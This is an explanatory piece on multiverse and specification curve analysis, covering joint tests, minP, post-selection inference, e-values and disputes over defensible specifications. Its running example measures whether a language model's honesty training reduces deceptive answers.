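The histogram for religiosity in the first fertility study, with its 7 significant results out of 120, was nearly flat. The second study had 502 women and also asked about political attitudes. It gave Steegen et al. one more way to estimate the start of the next period, because the women had reported when they expected it. This made 270 combinations, or 210 without the inconsistent ones. Four of the original study's five main results for these women were significant, with p-values of 0.004 or less. The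 multiverse gave a more mixed picture:

| Outcome in the second study | Original p-value | Share of 210 specifications with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.004 | 42% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 46% |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 57% |
| Fiscal attitudes | not significant | 8% |

The grids help explain why about half the specifications were significant for the first four outcomes. Each grid has 15 columns, which combine five definitions of high fertility with three ways of sorting women into single and attached. Its 14 rows cover the rules for estimating the next period and for excluding women. For religiosity, most cells were white when women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as attached. When those women counted as single or were left out, two of the five fertility definitions almost always gave a significant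 result, and one almost never did. The exclusion rules made little difference.

Steegen et al. recommended a more precise question about relationship status. A question that left no doubt about who was single would have cut the multiverse to a third of its size, leaving 40 specifications in the first study and 70 in the second. For voting and donations, they found no consistent pattern, and any of the choices seemed able to change the result.

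A grid of p-values shows neither the size nor the direction of an effect, so in the lab's example a fall of 0.4 points and a rise of 2.3 would get similar white cells. A curve shows both, but it scatters related specifications that a grid would keep side by side, which makes it harder to see when one choice matters only in combination with another. Very large multiverses are hard to draw either way. Simonsohn and colleagues plotted only 300 of their 1,728 hurricane specifications: the 50 highest estimates, the 50 lowest and a random 200 from the rest.

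### Measuring the influence of each choice

A reader can often tell by eye which choice moves the result, and comparing averages is one easy way to measure it. In the lab's example, the six specifications that count refusals as not deceptive give an average fall of 6.2 points, and the six that exclude refusals give 0.9. The averages for the two graders are 3.7 and 3.4, and those for the three prompt sets are 3.4, 3.9 and 3.4. By this measure, the refusal rule matters far more than the grader or the prompt set.

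Another way is to calculate the share of the variance that each choice explains:

1. The average of all 12 estimates is 3.545 points. Take each estimate's distance from this average, square it and add up the squares, which gives 111.5.
2. Replace each estimate with the average for its refusal rule. Both of these averages are 2.622 points from the overall average, so the squares now add up to 12 × 2.622² = 82.5.
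3. Divide the second total by the first. The refusal rule explains 82.5/111.5, or 74% of the variance.

The same calculation gives 0.3% for the grader and 0.5% for the prompt set. The other 25% comes from interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another. The interaction between the refusal rule and the prompt set accounts for 22% of the total. On the sales prompts, changing the refusal rule moves the estimate by nearly 9 points on average, because training added 70 refusals there. On the role-play prompts, training added only 20 refusals, and changing the rule moves the estimate by less than 2 points.

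A lab that looked only at the 0.5% might drop the prompt set from the grid as unimportant. If it then kept only the role-play prompts, its estimates would range from 2.5 to 4.5 points, and it would miss most of the problem with refusals. These percentages also depend on the options in the grid. If the lab added a careless third grader, the share attributed to the choice of grader would rise, even though graders A and B had not changed.

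Neither measure accounts for how precise each estimate is. In the cell with grader A and the sales prompts, the standard error rises from about 3.6 points when refusals count as not deceptive to 5.0 when the lab excludes them, because fewer answers remain. In *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026) therefore represent each specification by a distribution that captures both the estimate and its uncertainty, and measure the distances between these distributions. Two specifications with the same estimate can then be far apart if one is much less certain than the other.

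### Why the share of specifications is not a probability

In the lab's example, the deceptive rate falls in 11 of the 12 specifications. The curve lists only the results of the options someone wrote down, so this does not mean there is a 92% chance that the training reduced deception. Saraceno and Calcagnì do not assume that the options are a random sample of all possible analyses or that the frequency of a result is a probability.

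Adding a redundant option can change the shares in a specification curve a lot, so they are not probabilities. Suppose the lab adds a third refusal rule, which excludes partial as well as full refusals, and gets almost the same results as when it excludes only full ones. The grid now has 18 specifications, and the share with a fall of more than 3 points drops from 50% (6 of 12) to 33% (6 of 18), although the lab has learned almost nothing new about the model.

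The median of the curve isn't necessarily the best estimate either. The median of the 12 estimates is 3.25 points, but none of them lies between 2.5 and 4.0. One refusal rule produces all the estimates above this gap and the other produces all those below it, so 3.25 does not describe the result under either rule.

If a reader has a good reason to prefer one option, the relevant results are the ones that use it. Steegen et al. read their own results this way. If the definition of fertility that almost never gave a significant result is clearly the best, there is little evidence that fertility affects religiosity in the second study. If one of the two definitions that almost always gave a significant result is clearly the best, most of the remaining specifications support an effect. If there is no good reason to choose between these cases, they recommend reserving judgement.

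All the estimates can also be wrong in the same way. If both graders miss the same kind of lie, and training makes that kind more common, all 12 estimates will be too favourable and the curve will not show it. Agreement among specifications is also weak evidence because they share data, as the tutoring estimates do. In the hurricane study, 99% of the specifications pointed in the predicted direction, but Simonsohn and colleagues still judged the finding not robust at all.

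## How is a whole set of specifications tested at once?

If a treatment has no effect, about 5% of specifications will still be significant on average over many imaginary repetitions of the study. Because the specifications use the same data, the percentage that is significant in any one dataset can be far from 5%. So finding that 20% or 40% of a grid is significant does not establish that the effect is real.

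specr's *Inference with specification curve analysis*, the guide to a software package for these methods, contains an example with 24 specifications. The package generated 1,000 datasets with no effect. In 95% of them, between 0 and 10 of the 24 specifications were significant in the same direction. If the 24 tests had been independent, more than 4 would have been significant less than 1% of the time. So a researcher could find 8 significant specifications out of 24, nearly seven times the expected share, in data with no effect at all.

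A joint test measures how much the whole curve varies when there is no effect. In the usual version, proposed by Simonsohn and his co-authors, the researcher makes many datasets in which the null hypothesis is true by construction, runs the entire grid on each, and counts how often the results are at least as strong as those from the real data.

### Shuffling the treatment

In an experiment, the researcher can make the null hypothesis true by shuffling the treatment. The school district would keep every pupil's marks, age and family income as they are and draw new lottery winners at random. Any difference between the new "winners" and "losers" would then be due to chance.

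In the honesty example, each of the 600 prompts has one answer from before training and one from after, so the lab can shuffle within prompts:

1. Toss a coin for each prompt. On heads, swap the two answers, along with both graders' verdicts on them and the record of whether the model refused.
2. Run all 12 specifications on the swapped data and save the 12 estimates.
3. Repeat 500 times.

The swapped data preserve the overlap that makes the specifications agree with one another. Graders A and B still score the same answers, and the two refusal rules still apply to the same refusals. The 500 curves therefore show the results that 12 specifications this similar produce when training has no effect.

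The method depends on one assumption, exchangeability, which means any unit could equally well have received any treatment. A lottery guarantees this. Simonsohn and colleagues also treated hurricane names as exchangeable, but the assumption is less secure there because, as they note in their supplement, storms before 1979 all had names of one gender. The shuffling also took a lot of computing, because running 1,728 specifications on each of 500 shuffles requires 864,000 regressions.

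### Three ways to summarise a curve

To compare the real curve with the shuffled ones, the researcher has to reduce each curve to a single number. The 2020 version of Simonsohn and colleagues' method has three such numbers:

- **Median estimate.** This is the middle of the curve, 3.25 points in the lab's example.
- **Share significant in the predicted direction.** In the lab's example, it is 1 of 12.
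- **Combined Z.** The researcher converts each p-value to a z-score, the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero, with a minus sign if the estimate goes the wrong way. Stouffer's method adds the z-scores and divides by the square root of how many there are. The lab's 12 z-scores add up to 11.0, which gives 11.0/√12, or about 3.2.

If the specifications were independent, a combined Z of 3.2 would be very strong evidence, with a one-sided p-value (counting only results in the predicted direction) of about 0.0008. If instead the four specifications for each prompt set always gave the same z-score, the lab would really have three tests, each counted four times. The combined Z would then have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, and the p-value would be about 0.06. The correct p-value lies somewhere between these two, and the shuffled curves are used to estimate it.

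Suppose 15 of the 500 shuffled datasets have a median at least as large as 3.25 points. The p-value is (15 + 1)/(500 + 1) = 16/501, or about 0.03. The extra 1 counts the real dataset, which is one of the possible arrangements, and including it prevents a p-value of exactly zero. The table gives results for all three statistics, with invented counts.

| Statistic | Real value | Shuffles at least as extreme | p-value |
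|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 3.25 points | 15 of 500 | 0.03 |
| Share significant in the predicted direction | 1 of 12 | 60 of 500 | 0.12 |
| Combined Z | 3.2 | 20 of 500 | 0.04 |

The three p-values fall on both sides of 0.05, so choosing a statistic is also an analytic choice that can change the conclusion. A lab that computed all three and reported only the smallest would be reporting selectively, so labs should name their main statistic in advance.

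The published examples also gave mixed results. In their 2015 working paper, Simonsohn and colleagues had not yet adopted the combined Z and used the share of estimates that point in the same direction instead. They got these p-values:

| Finding | Median estimate | Share in the same direction | Share significant in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names, more deaths | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
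| Black names, fewer calls | below 0.002 | 0.125 | below 0.002 |
| Black names, less gain from a better CV | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The hurricane study's p-value of 0.85 means that 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets had at least as many significant specifications as the 37 in the real data. In the CV experiment, all 90 specifications showed fewer calls for Black names, but the p-value for that agreement is 0.125. Simonsohn and his co-authors count ties as half, so all 90 specifications must also have agreed in sign in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets. The CV finding counts as robust because of the size and significance of its estimates.

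### Data without random assignment

Shuffling can mislead when the treatment was not randomly assigned. If families choose whether to buy tutoring, richer pupils are more likely to have it. Shuffling would remove both the effect of tutoring and the link between tutoring and income, so the shuffled data would differ from the real data in two ways.

For such data, the researcher removes the estimated effect from the outcome. If one specification estimates that tutoring adds 3 marks, the researcher subtracts 3 marks from every tutored pupil's score, and the same specification now estimates exactly zero. In symbols, the new outcome is y* = y − bx, where x is the treatment and b is the estimate. Each specification has its own b and so its own y*. The researcher then draws a bootstrap sample, picking pupils at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, refits every specification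 on it, and repeats this many times. Using the same pupils for every specification preserves the correlation between the results.

The calculation is easy to get wrong. An early version of the function in specr refitted the specifications on too many rows, which made the null curves too narrow and the p-values too small. The developers have since replaced the function and advise anyone who used the early version to recompute their results.

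Simonsohn and colleagues tested the bootstrap on simulated counts that broke the assumptions of the analyst's model, a Poisson regression. The analyst had five imperfect measures of a predictor and ran one specification for each. When the predictor had no effect, each specification gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, but the joint tests did so 5% of the time or slightly more. When the effect was real, the joint tests detected it more often than the individual specifications, and the combined Z detected it most often.

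Girardi, Vesely and colleagues (2022), in *Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)*, argue that this success does not extend to all such models. When an outcome can only be 0 or 1, such as passing an exam, a logistic regression works with the logarithm of the odds, which is minus infinity for a 0 and plus infinity for a 1. Subtracting an estimated effect from infinity changes nothing, so the effect stays in the data. The same problem affects zeros in a Poisson regression. Their simulation also included a background variable that influenced both predictor and outcome, which Simonsohn and his co-authors had left out of theirs. Girardi and colleagues advise against the bootstrap for these models, and specr accepts only models that are linear in the outcome.

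### What a joint rejection means

When a joint test rejects the null hypothesis, the researcher can conclude that at least one specification in the grid reflects a real association. The test does not identify which one, and the others may show only noise.

An association that is significant in a joint test may not be causal. The test cannot detect the influence of a missing variable, such as minutes played in the red-card data, because removing the estimated effect also removes whatever that variable contributed to it. The association may also be tiny, since with enough observations the test will reject the null hypothesis even for a tutoring effect of a tenth of a mark.

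Even in a randomised experiment, shuffling the data may test a different null hypothesis from the one the researcher cares about. The lab's swaps create data in which training has no effect on anything, including how often the model refuses. The joint p-value of 0.03 may therefore reflect only the rise in refusals. Mandl and colleagues describe a similar problem with comparisons of two averages, where shuffling the group labels also forces the groups to have the same variance.

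A non-significant joint test is also ambiguous, because unsuitable analyses can outnumber the ones that detect a real effect. Mandl and colleagues imagine 99 unsuitable analyses that miss a real effect and one good analysis that finds it. The median of the 100 estimates would be close to zero, and a test based on that median would almost certainly not reject the null hypothesis.

### Adjusting the smallest p-value

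Mandl and colleagues take the smallest p-value in the grid, the one a p-hacker would report, and correct it for the search. Their method, minP, uses the same shuffled datasets as the joint test but records only the smallest p-value from each. The adjusted p-value is the share of shuffled datasets whose smallest p-value is at least as small as the real one.

For example, a study of diet before pregnancy reported that women who ate breakfast cereal were more likely to have boys (p = 0.0034). The researchers had also tested many other foods. When critics shuffled the babies' sexes, a p-value that small appeared for some food about 28% of the time, so the adjusted p-value is 0.28.

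In the honesty example, the smallest of the 12 p-values is 0.029. If 75 of the 500 shuffled datasets contain a p-value of 0.029 or less, the adjusted p-value is 76/501, or 0.15. The Bonferroni correction would give 12 × 0.029, or 0.35.

The minP method controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the set. Mandl and colleagues tested this on 48 specifications of a study of oxygen levels during brain surgery, replacing the real outcomes with random ones. Without adjustment, at least one specification was significant in about 70% of datasets with 100 patients and 76% of those with 3,000, about as often as with 23 to 28 independent tests. With minP, the rate stayed at 5% for every sample size, while Bonferroni was stricter than necessary. On small samples of the real data, where the researchers expected a strong relationship, minP found more significant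 specifications than Bonferroni and fewer than no adjustment.

In general, minP guarantees only weak control, meaning that the 5% limit is sure to hold only when every null hypothesis in the set is true. If some specifications have real effects, the limit may not hold for the others. Mandl and colleagues consider this acceptable because the specifications test versions of the same loosely worded claim, and a false positive for one version matters little if another version is true. This argument is weaker when the versions have different estimands. If training makes the model refuse more but leaves its answers just as deceptive, a false positive among the specifications that exclude refusals would mislead the lab about what it most wants to know.

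### Post-selection inference

Girardi and colleagues' method keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% whatever mix of true and false null hypotheses the grid contains, a property called strong control. It also handles background variables and many outcomes that are not suited to the bootstrap. It is a form of post-selection inference, so its conclusions remain valid even if the researcher chooses a specification after seeing all the results.

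The method starts by calculating how much each observation contributes to the evidence. Suppose a pupil had a 50% chance of being tutored, given family income and the other background variables, and was tutored. The pupil scored 6 marks more than those variables predict. The contribution is the product of the two differences from prediction, 0.5 × 6 = 3. An untutored pupil with the same 50% chance who scored 4 marks more than predicted contributes −0.5 × 4 = −2. If tutoring has no effect, the positive and negative contributions should roughly cancel out.

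The researcher then does the following:

1. Add up the contributions in each specification and divide by the standard deviation of the sum, which gives a score.
2. Flip the sign of each pupil's contribution at random, using the same flips in every specification, and recalculate the scores.
3. Record the largest score in the grid, ignoring its sign, and repeat with new random flips.
4. For each specification, calculate the share of repetitions (counting the unflipped data as one) in which the largest score is at least as big as that specification's real score. This is its adjusted p-value.

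Girardi and colleagues illustrate the flips with two simulated datasets of 100 observations, each with a background variable that affects the outcome and is strongly correlated with the predictor. In the dataset where the predictor had no effect, its raw correlation with the outcome was 0.67, but it fell to −0.01 after they removed the influence of the background variable. In the dataset with a real effect, the correlation after the same adjustment was 0.83, and one set of random flips reduced it to −0.05.

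The researcher can reject the null hypothesis for every specification whose adjusted p-value is below 0.05 and report any of them as the preferred analysis. A lower limit on the share of specifications with a real effect is less specific but sometimes easier to obtain. The researcher can calculate this limit for any subset, such as the lab's six specifications that count refusals as not deceptive, without further correction.

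These guarantees are approximate and become more accurate as the sample grows. They require independent observations, none of which dominates the total, and a correct model for the average outcome. They hold even if the model's variance is wrong. Girardi and colleagues report that the method controls false positives well even in small samples. They simulated grids of five closely related specifications to compare its global test with the bootstrap, which needs far more computing because it refits every model on each resample.

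### E-values

In *e-values for multiplicity control in multiverse analysis*, Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2026) propose a method that needs no assumption about how the specifications are correlated. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payout on a £1 bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds, where a payout of £20 would be surprising if the null hypothesis were true. Because the average is at most 1, a true null hypothesis produces an e-value of 20 or more at most 5% of the time. Rejecting the null hypothesis when the e-value is at least 1/0.05 = 20 therefore keeps the false-positive rate at 5% or less.

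For a whole grid, Rognon-Vael and Rossell control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results a researcher declares significant. This is looser than controlling the family-wise error rate because it allows a few false positives among many real findings. In the standard procedure for e-values, the researcher ranks the m specifications by e-value and keeps the top k, where k is the largest number for which the kth e-value is at least m/(0.05k). With 12 specifications, keeping only one requires an e-value of at least 240, while keeping all 12 requires each to reach 20.

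The procedure works because each false positive adds 1/k to the share of false results, and the threshold ensures that 1/k is at most 0.05 × e/m. Adding these up over all the specifications with no real effect shows that the share averages at most 0.05, since each of their e-values averages at most 1. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are correlated, so the 0.05 limit holds even when the specifications overlap.

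Using e-values reduces power, the chance of detecting a real effect. One valid way to convert a p-value to an e-value is 1/(2√p). This turns the lab's smallest p-value, 0.029, into an e-value of 2.9, while an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of about 0.0006. In simulations of linear and logistic regression, Rognon-Vael and Rossell found that converting p-values in this general way detected more real effects than two methods that construct e-values differently. Power was still only moderate unless the sample or the effect was large.

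Their grid is narrower than most. It combines different treatments, outcomes and sometimes subgroups, but every model includes all the background variables, because dropping one can change the estimand. For the same reason, they object to taking a median over models with different background variables. They also cite a specification curve analysis that found almost no association, on average, between teenagers' technology use and well-being. That average combined a near-zero association for television with a larger one for mobile phones. In their own analysis of teenagers, internet and social media use were associated with depression, low self-esteem and problems with peers.

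All these methods correct only for the specifications the researcher includes. If the lab had tried 40 prompt sets and put the three best in its grid, shuffling the answers to those three would give a p-value that is too small. Girardi and colleagues therefore require the researcher to fix the list of reasonable specifications before running any of them. An AI agent that builds its list as it searches needs a different kind of correction, such as the recently proposed m-value.

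## Which specifications count as defensible?

A joint test can show that the results of 12 specifications would be unlikely if there were no effect, but someone first had to choose the 12. Critics of multiverse analysis focus on that choice, because a researcher who might have picked a favorable analysis can instead pick a favorable set of specifications.

Rohrer and colleagues describe how two teams built different grids for the same three datasets. Orben and Przybylski (2019) ran a specification curve analysis and concluded that any association between teenagers' use of digital technology and their well-being is small. Twenge and her co-authors doubted some of the analytic choices and ran their own specification curve. In 2022 they reported a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Rohrer and colleagues think that even researchers who are not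 selecting for a result may build different multiverses.

### What belongs in a grid

Simonsohn and colleagues include a specification if it is consistent with the theory under test, the researcher expects it to be statistically valid, and it does not duplicate another specification in the set. In the hurricane study, the second criterion ruled out the model for data with many zeros. The third rules out including several near-identical logarithms.

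Competent researchers can apply these criteria and still draw up different lists of specifications. If two researchers have nearly the same list but each publishes only one favourite analysis, their papers may conflict. Publishing full curves removes that conflict, because the two curves will be almost identical. If their lists barely overlap, perhaps because one is a behavioural economist and the other a neoclassical one, the curves may still disagree, but readers can see that the dispute is about which analyses are valid. Simonsohn and his co-authors expect their method to help such debates without settling them.

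Short et al. suggest treating a specification as defensible if it would survive peer review as the only analysis in the paper. They apply this test to whole specifications because options that are fine separately can fail in combination. For example, a small sample may not support both a strict rule for removing outliers and a complicated model, even if each is reasonable on its own.

### Equivalent and non-equivalent options

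Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that researchers need a stricter test before they put options in the same grid. Two options can both be defensible even though the researcher has good reason to expect different answers from them. The two psychologists list three common reasons:

- **One option measures the concept better.** A 25-item questionnaire will usually measure well-being better than one of its items.
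- **The options estimate different effects.** Adjusting for another variable can do this.
- **One option gives a more precise estimate.** In one study of generosity, the exclusion rules left samples of anywhere from 114 to 300 people.

They then sort analytic choices into three types. If the options are equivalent for practical purposes, they belong in one grid. If some are clearly better, the researcher should drop the worse ones or analyse them separately. If nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, or which is better, the researcher should run a separate grid for each and treat the analysis as exploratory.

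Counting inferior options as defensible can quickly leave the good specifications outnumbered. With five choices of two options each, there are 2⁵ = 32 specifications. If each choice has one better option, only 1 of the 32, or 3%, uses the better option every time. With three options at each choice, only 1 in 243, or 0.4%, uses the best option every time.

Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated data for 300 people in which inflammation raises depression both directly, with a standardised effect of 0.20, and indirectly, by causing pain. They wanted to estimate the direct effect. The data included four blood markers of inflammation, one of them poor, and four variables that an analyst might adjust for. Combining 19 ways to use the markers, 16 sets of adjustment variables and 4 rules for outliers gave 1,216 specifications.

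They then applied their own classification. They kept two composites of the markers and three outlier rules, which they judged equivalent. They fixed the adjustments for age, pain and genotype on causal grounds. They treated the adjustment for fatigue as uncertain, so they ran one grid without it and one with it.

| Grid | Specifications | Range of estimates | Median | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
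| Every combination | 1,216 | −0.16 to 0.25 | 0.01 | 27% |
| Classified options, fatigue left out | 6 | 0.14 to 0.16 | 0.15 | all 6 |
| Classified options, fatigue included | 6 | −0.04 to 0.01 | −0.02 | none |

Leaving fatigue out is correct because Del Giudice and Gangestad generated the data so that depression causes fatigue. The median of 0.15 is below 0.20 mainly because the blood markers measure inflammation imperfectly. A researcher who relied on the median of the full grid would have concluded that inflammation has no effect. The full specification curve is less misleading than its median because, as Del Giudice and Gangestad concede, most analysts would notice from it that the sign of the effect depends on whether fatigue is included.

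The example favours their method because they knew which answer was right. The two causal models of fatigue fit the data equally well, so a researcher without that knowledge would have to report that the effect is either about 0.15 or about zero, depending on what causes fatigue.

### Options that answer a different question

Suppose tutoring works partly by getting pupils to do more homework. An analysis that adjusts for homework estimates only the benefit that comes through other routes, while one that doesn't adjust for it estimates the whole benefit. Both estimates can be correct, so the gap between them does not mean the finding is fragile.

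In a 2018 draft, Simonsohn and his co-authors called analyses with and without a set of background variables "different answers to different questions". But Patel and his co-authors varied only the background variables, 13 in all, including heart disease and diabetes. If a good diet lowers mortality partly by preventing heart disease, adjusting for heart disease should shrink the estimated effect of diet. Del Giudice and Gangestad object to reading that kind of change as instability.

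Excluding refusals in the honesty example also changes the question, from how often a prompt leads to a deceptive answer to how often an answer is deceptive. The second rate matters more to a user who has received an answer and is deciding whether to trust it. By grader A's count, that rate is 21.8% for the trained model on the sales prompts.

The comparison with the untrained model's 22.2% is harder to interpret, because the untrained model answered 180 of the prompts and the trained one only 110. Assume that all 110 are among the 180. The untrained model gave 40 deceptive answers, and there are two extreme possibilities:

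- All 40 were answers to the 70 prompts that the trained model now refuses. The untrained model then never deceived on the other 110, and training raised the rate on those prompts from 0% to 21.8%.
- All 40 were answers to the 110 prompts that the trained model still answers. Training then cut the rate on those prompts from 36.4% to 21.8%.

The near-zero change could therefore hide a rise of 21.8 points or a fall of 14.5 points on the prompts that both versions answer. The lab can check which is closer to the truth because it has both models' answers to every prompt. In most experiments each person receives only one treatment, so researchers can't check this directly.

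Under Del Giudice and Gangestad's classification, the two refusal rules belong in separate grids. The median fall is 6.5 points across the six specifications that count refusals as not deceptive and 1.2 points across the six that exclude refusals.

### Options that bias the estimate

Adjusting for fatigue in the simulation gives a wrong answer to the original question, rather than an answer to a different one, because fatigue is a consequence of both inflammation and depression. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation must be tired for some other reason, and depression is a common one. Within that group, low inflammation therefore goes with more depression, even though inflammation causes depression.

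A simplified version with three variables, each with a standard deviation of 1, shows the size of the problem. In it, each unit of inflammation raises depression by 0.2 and directly raises fatigue by 0.3, and each unit of depression raises fatigue by 0.6.

1. The correlation between inflammation and depression is 0.2.
2. The correlation between inflammation and fatigue is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42.
3. The correlation between depression and fatigue is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.66.
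4. After adjustment for fatigue, the estimated effect of inflammation is (0.2 − 0.42 × 0.66)/(1 − 0.42²), or about −0.09.

The estimate has the wrong sign, and a larger sample would make it more precise without correcting the sign. If the analyst tries every combination of adjustment variables, half of them include fatigue.

### Near-copies and weak measures

A large number of trivially different options can also distort a curve. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, imagine an analyst who calculates the mean of a billion observations, then recalculates it a million times, each time dropping a different observation near the mean. The results would be almost identical and would look like impressive evidence of robustness, although the analyst has not tested any choice that matters.

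In their 2019 study, Orben and Przybylski measured well-being with full questionnaires and with single items and small combinations of items, which gave them more than 15,000 shortened measures. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimated reliability, the share of a measure's variance that is signal and not noise, at about 0.80 for a full 25-item questionnaire, 0.39 for four items and 0.14 for one. The observed correlation is proportional to the square root of reliability, so a single item would show only about two-fifths of the association found with the full questionnaire. A specification curve made up largely of such measures will have a median too close to zero.

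### Padding and trimming

Anyone who wants a particular result can exploit these problems. Suppose a critic of the honesty training replaces the rule that excludes refusals with five versions that differ slightly in how evasive an answer must be to count as a refusal. The grid then has 36 specifications, and if all five versions give the same results, the median fall shrinks from 3.25 points to 1.4. A supporter could instead make five near-copies of the other rule, which would raise the median to 6.0.

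The supporter could also drop the rule that excludes refusals, leaving only estimates that show a fall of 4 to 8 points. They could reasonably justify this because the two rules have different estimands, and the joint test would not detect the omission. Specifications can also disappear unintentionally. Linde and colleagues reran a study that used language models to classify text, and some models failed to produce usable output. They note that published papers rarely mention such failures.

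Del Giudice and Gangestad anticipate the objection that their approach would let researchers cherry-pick which specifications to include, and they answer that researchers must justify each classification with theory or evidence. They also limit which evidence counts. In the simulation, they were willing to question a blood marker because it barely correlated with the other markers, but not because of its correlation with depression, the outcome. A reason for dropping an option is more credible if the researcher could have given it without seeing how the option affects the result.

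Del Giudice and Gangestad were not neutral on this subject. In 2019 both were on a team that reported evidence on whether women's preferences for muscular men change over the menstrual cycle. Stern and colleagues replied with a multiverse analysis that found no robust evidence for such changes. Del Giudice and Gangestad use that reply as an example of a badly built grid. It included five measures of upper-body strength, but only two independently predicted how physically dominant other people judged the men to be, and a composite of those two gave larger effects. They chose the two measures by a criterion separate from women's preferences, which meets their own standard, but the choice also favoured their side of the argument.

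Rohrer and colleagues doubt that the classification can settle such disputes, because it depends on each researcher's knowledge of the subject and of statistics. In the worst case, without preregistration, researchers could decide which options are equivalent by looking at which ones support their conclusion. They could also omit an entire unfavorable multiverse from the paper.

### Two ways to read the results

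The damage from a badly chosen grid depends on how people read it. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, distinguish an estimate-centric reading, where the estimates are meaningful apart from the specifications that produced them, from a specification-centric one, where each estimate must be interpreted together with its specification. They cite a review by Modrák that found about a quarter of multiverse analyses take the estimate-centric approach.

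A researcher who reports a median, a share of significant results or a joint p-value is treating the estimates as a distribution to summarise, which is appealing when there are thousands of them. In *The Many Worlds of Analysis*, the opening chapter of their textbook *Multiverse Analysis* (2025), Young and Cumberworth present the method as a way to show how much results depend on the evidence and how much on researchers' subjective choices. In the book, they prefer to plot the estimates as a smooth density curve. But a density curve looks like a probability distribution, so readers may assume that the most common estimate is the most likely to be true. Hall and colleagues call this the illusion of probability. They would treat any estimate that appears even once in the grid as a possible answer. This approach works only if every specification is justified, and Rohrer and colleagues suspect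 that few authors will find it attractive, since journals reward confirmation.

In the specification-centric reading, the grid shows which choices matter. Steegen et al. leaned this way and did not want a multiverse to end in a single number, though they suggested ways to calculate one. Their options, which came from the criticised researchers' earlier papers, were better suited to showing what those researchers might have reported than to estimating the truth about fertility and politics. Hullman (2026), in the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, recalls Gelman, one of Steegen's co-authors, saying something like they had not expected people to start doing multiverse analyses.

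A recent dispute in political science was about this difference. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) ran 3.6 billion specifications, counted how often results were significant and in which direction, and concluded that findings in their field lack robustness. Auspurg, who had also criticised the red-card study, replied that many of the specifications broke the assumptions of regression or answered different questions. The results became more stable when she removed most of the unjustified specifications. In their rejoinder, Ganslmeier and Vlandas described their method as a way to identify which assumptions matter most, a more modest claim that is easier to defend when the specifications vary in quality.

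Padding does much less harm to a map than to a summary. If the critic adds five near-copies of a refusal rule, the median shifts a lot, but the map still shows that the refusal rule separates the high estimates from the low ones. Trimming harms both, because a map can't show the effect of an omitted option.

### Weighting, pruning and separate curves

Weighting can limit the influence of a bad grid. Leamer called a relationship robust only if it was significant in every model, so a single bad specification could overturn it. Sala-i-Martin (1997) used a weighted average of the test results instead. Weights work well against near-copies. If the critic's five versions of one refusal rule share the weight of a single option, the average returns to what it was before the extra versions were added, though somebody still has to decide that they are versions of one rule.

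Other weights can make things worse. Model averaging usually gives more weight to models that fit the data better. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulated data, fatigue has a correlation of 0.65 with depression, whereas no blood marker's correlation exceeds 0.13. Models that adjust for fatigue will therefore fit much better, even though they are the biased ones. Precision weighting, which usually weights each estimate by 1 divided by its squared standard error, has a similar flaw in the honesty example. For grader A and the sales prompts, the estimate that counts refusals as not deceptive has a standard error of 3.6 points, and the other has 5.0. The first would get about two-thirds of the total weight, only because it uses more prompts. No weighting can fix a mixture of estimands, because averaging the answers to two different questions doesn't answer either one.

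Pruning can remove specifications from the analysis or only detail from the display. The software tool Boba lets users refine a grid by model quality, but Rohrer and colleagues point out that the researcher then has to correct for having selected models with the same data. Linde, Sun and Chan prune only the display. Their algorithm splits the estimates by whichever choice best separates high from low, splits each group again, and then deletes the splits that explain little. On a reduced version of the hurricane grid, with 144 specifications, the pruned tree explained 91% of the variance and identified the one combination of options that consistently gave negative estimates. They stress that the tree does not indicate whether any option is defensible.

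Reporting each subset of specifications separately deals directly with mixed estimands. Linde and colleagues did this in reanalysing a study of politicians' language, plotting one curve for a simple regression and another for a model that accounted for the grouping of the data. But Rohrer and colleagues expect uncertain choices to be common in social science, and each one multiplies the number of curves. Five uncertain choices with two options each would give 32 curves, and the reader would have to decide which to believe.

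None of these methods can replace a judgement about which options belong in the grid, but other people can check that judgement before the results exist. Short et al. recommend preregistering both the grid and the reasons for including each option, which prevents researchers from trimming the grid once they know the results. Linde and colleagues go further and propose that independent experts review the grid as part of a registered report and remove bad options. AI agents can do some of this screening too.

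Experts will not always agree either. The study of politicians' language classified sentences with a language model chosen for having the highest F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy. Linde and colleagues could not easily decide whether other classifiers were equivalent to it. The others had lower scores, which would usually exclude them from the grid. But a classifier with a good overall score can still make more mistakes about some political parties than others, which would bias the comparison between parties, and some of the models also failed more often to classify sentences for some parties. Linde and colleagues kept the alternatives and ran 960 specifications, most of which a reviewer who trusted the F1 score would have told them to delete.

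## Do AI analysts disagree as human analysts do?

An AI analyst is an AI agent that takes a dataset and a question, then writes and runs the analysis itself. It can do the work of one team in a many-analysts study in about an hour, for a few dollars. Several groups have now repeated the human studies with AI analysts.

### Red cards again

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran AI analysts nearly 5,000 times on three datasets. One was the red-card data, and another came from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance changes how long programmers take to finish coding tasks. The third was a long-running survey of American voters, which the analysts used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views more consistent with their declared ideology.

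Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand for each dataset. For the red-card data, it was the difference in the probability of a red card between dark- and light-skinned players, adjusted for other variables. Unlike the human red-card teams, the AI analysts were therefore all asked to estimate the same quantity, but they still chose how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which model to fit.

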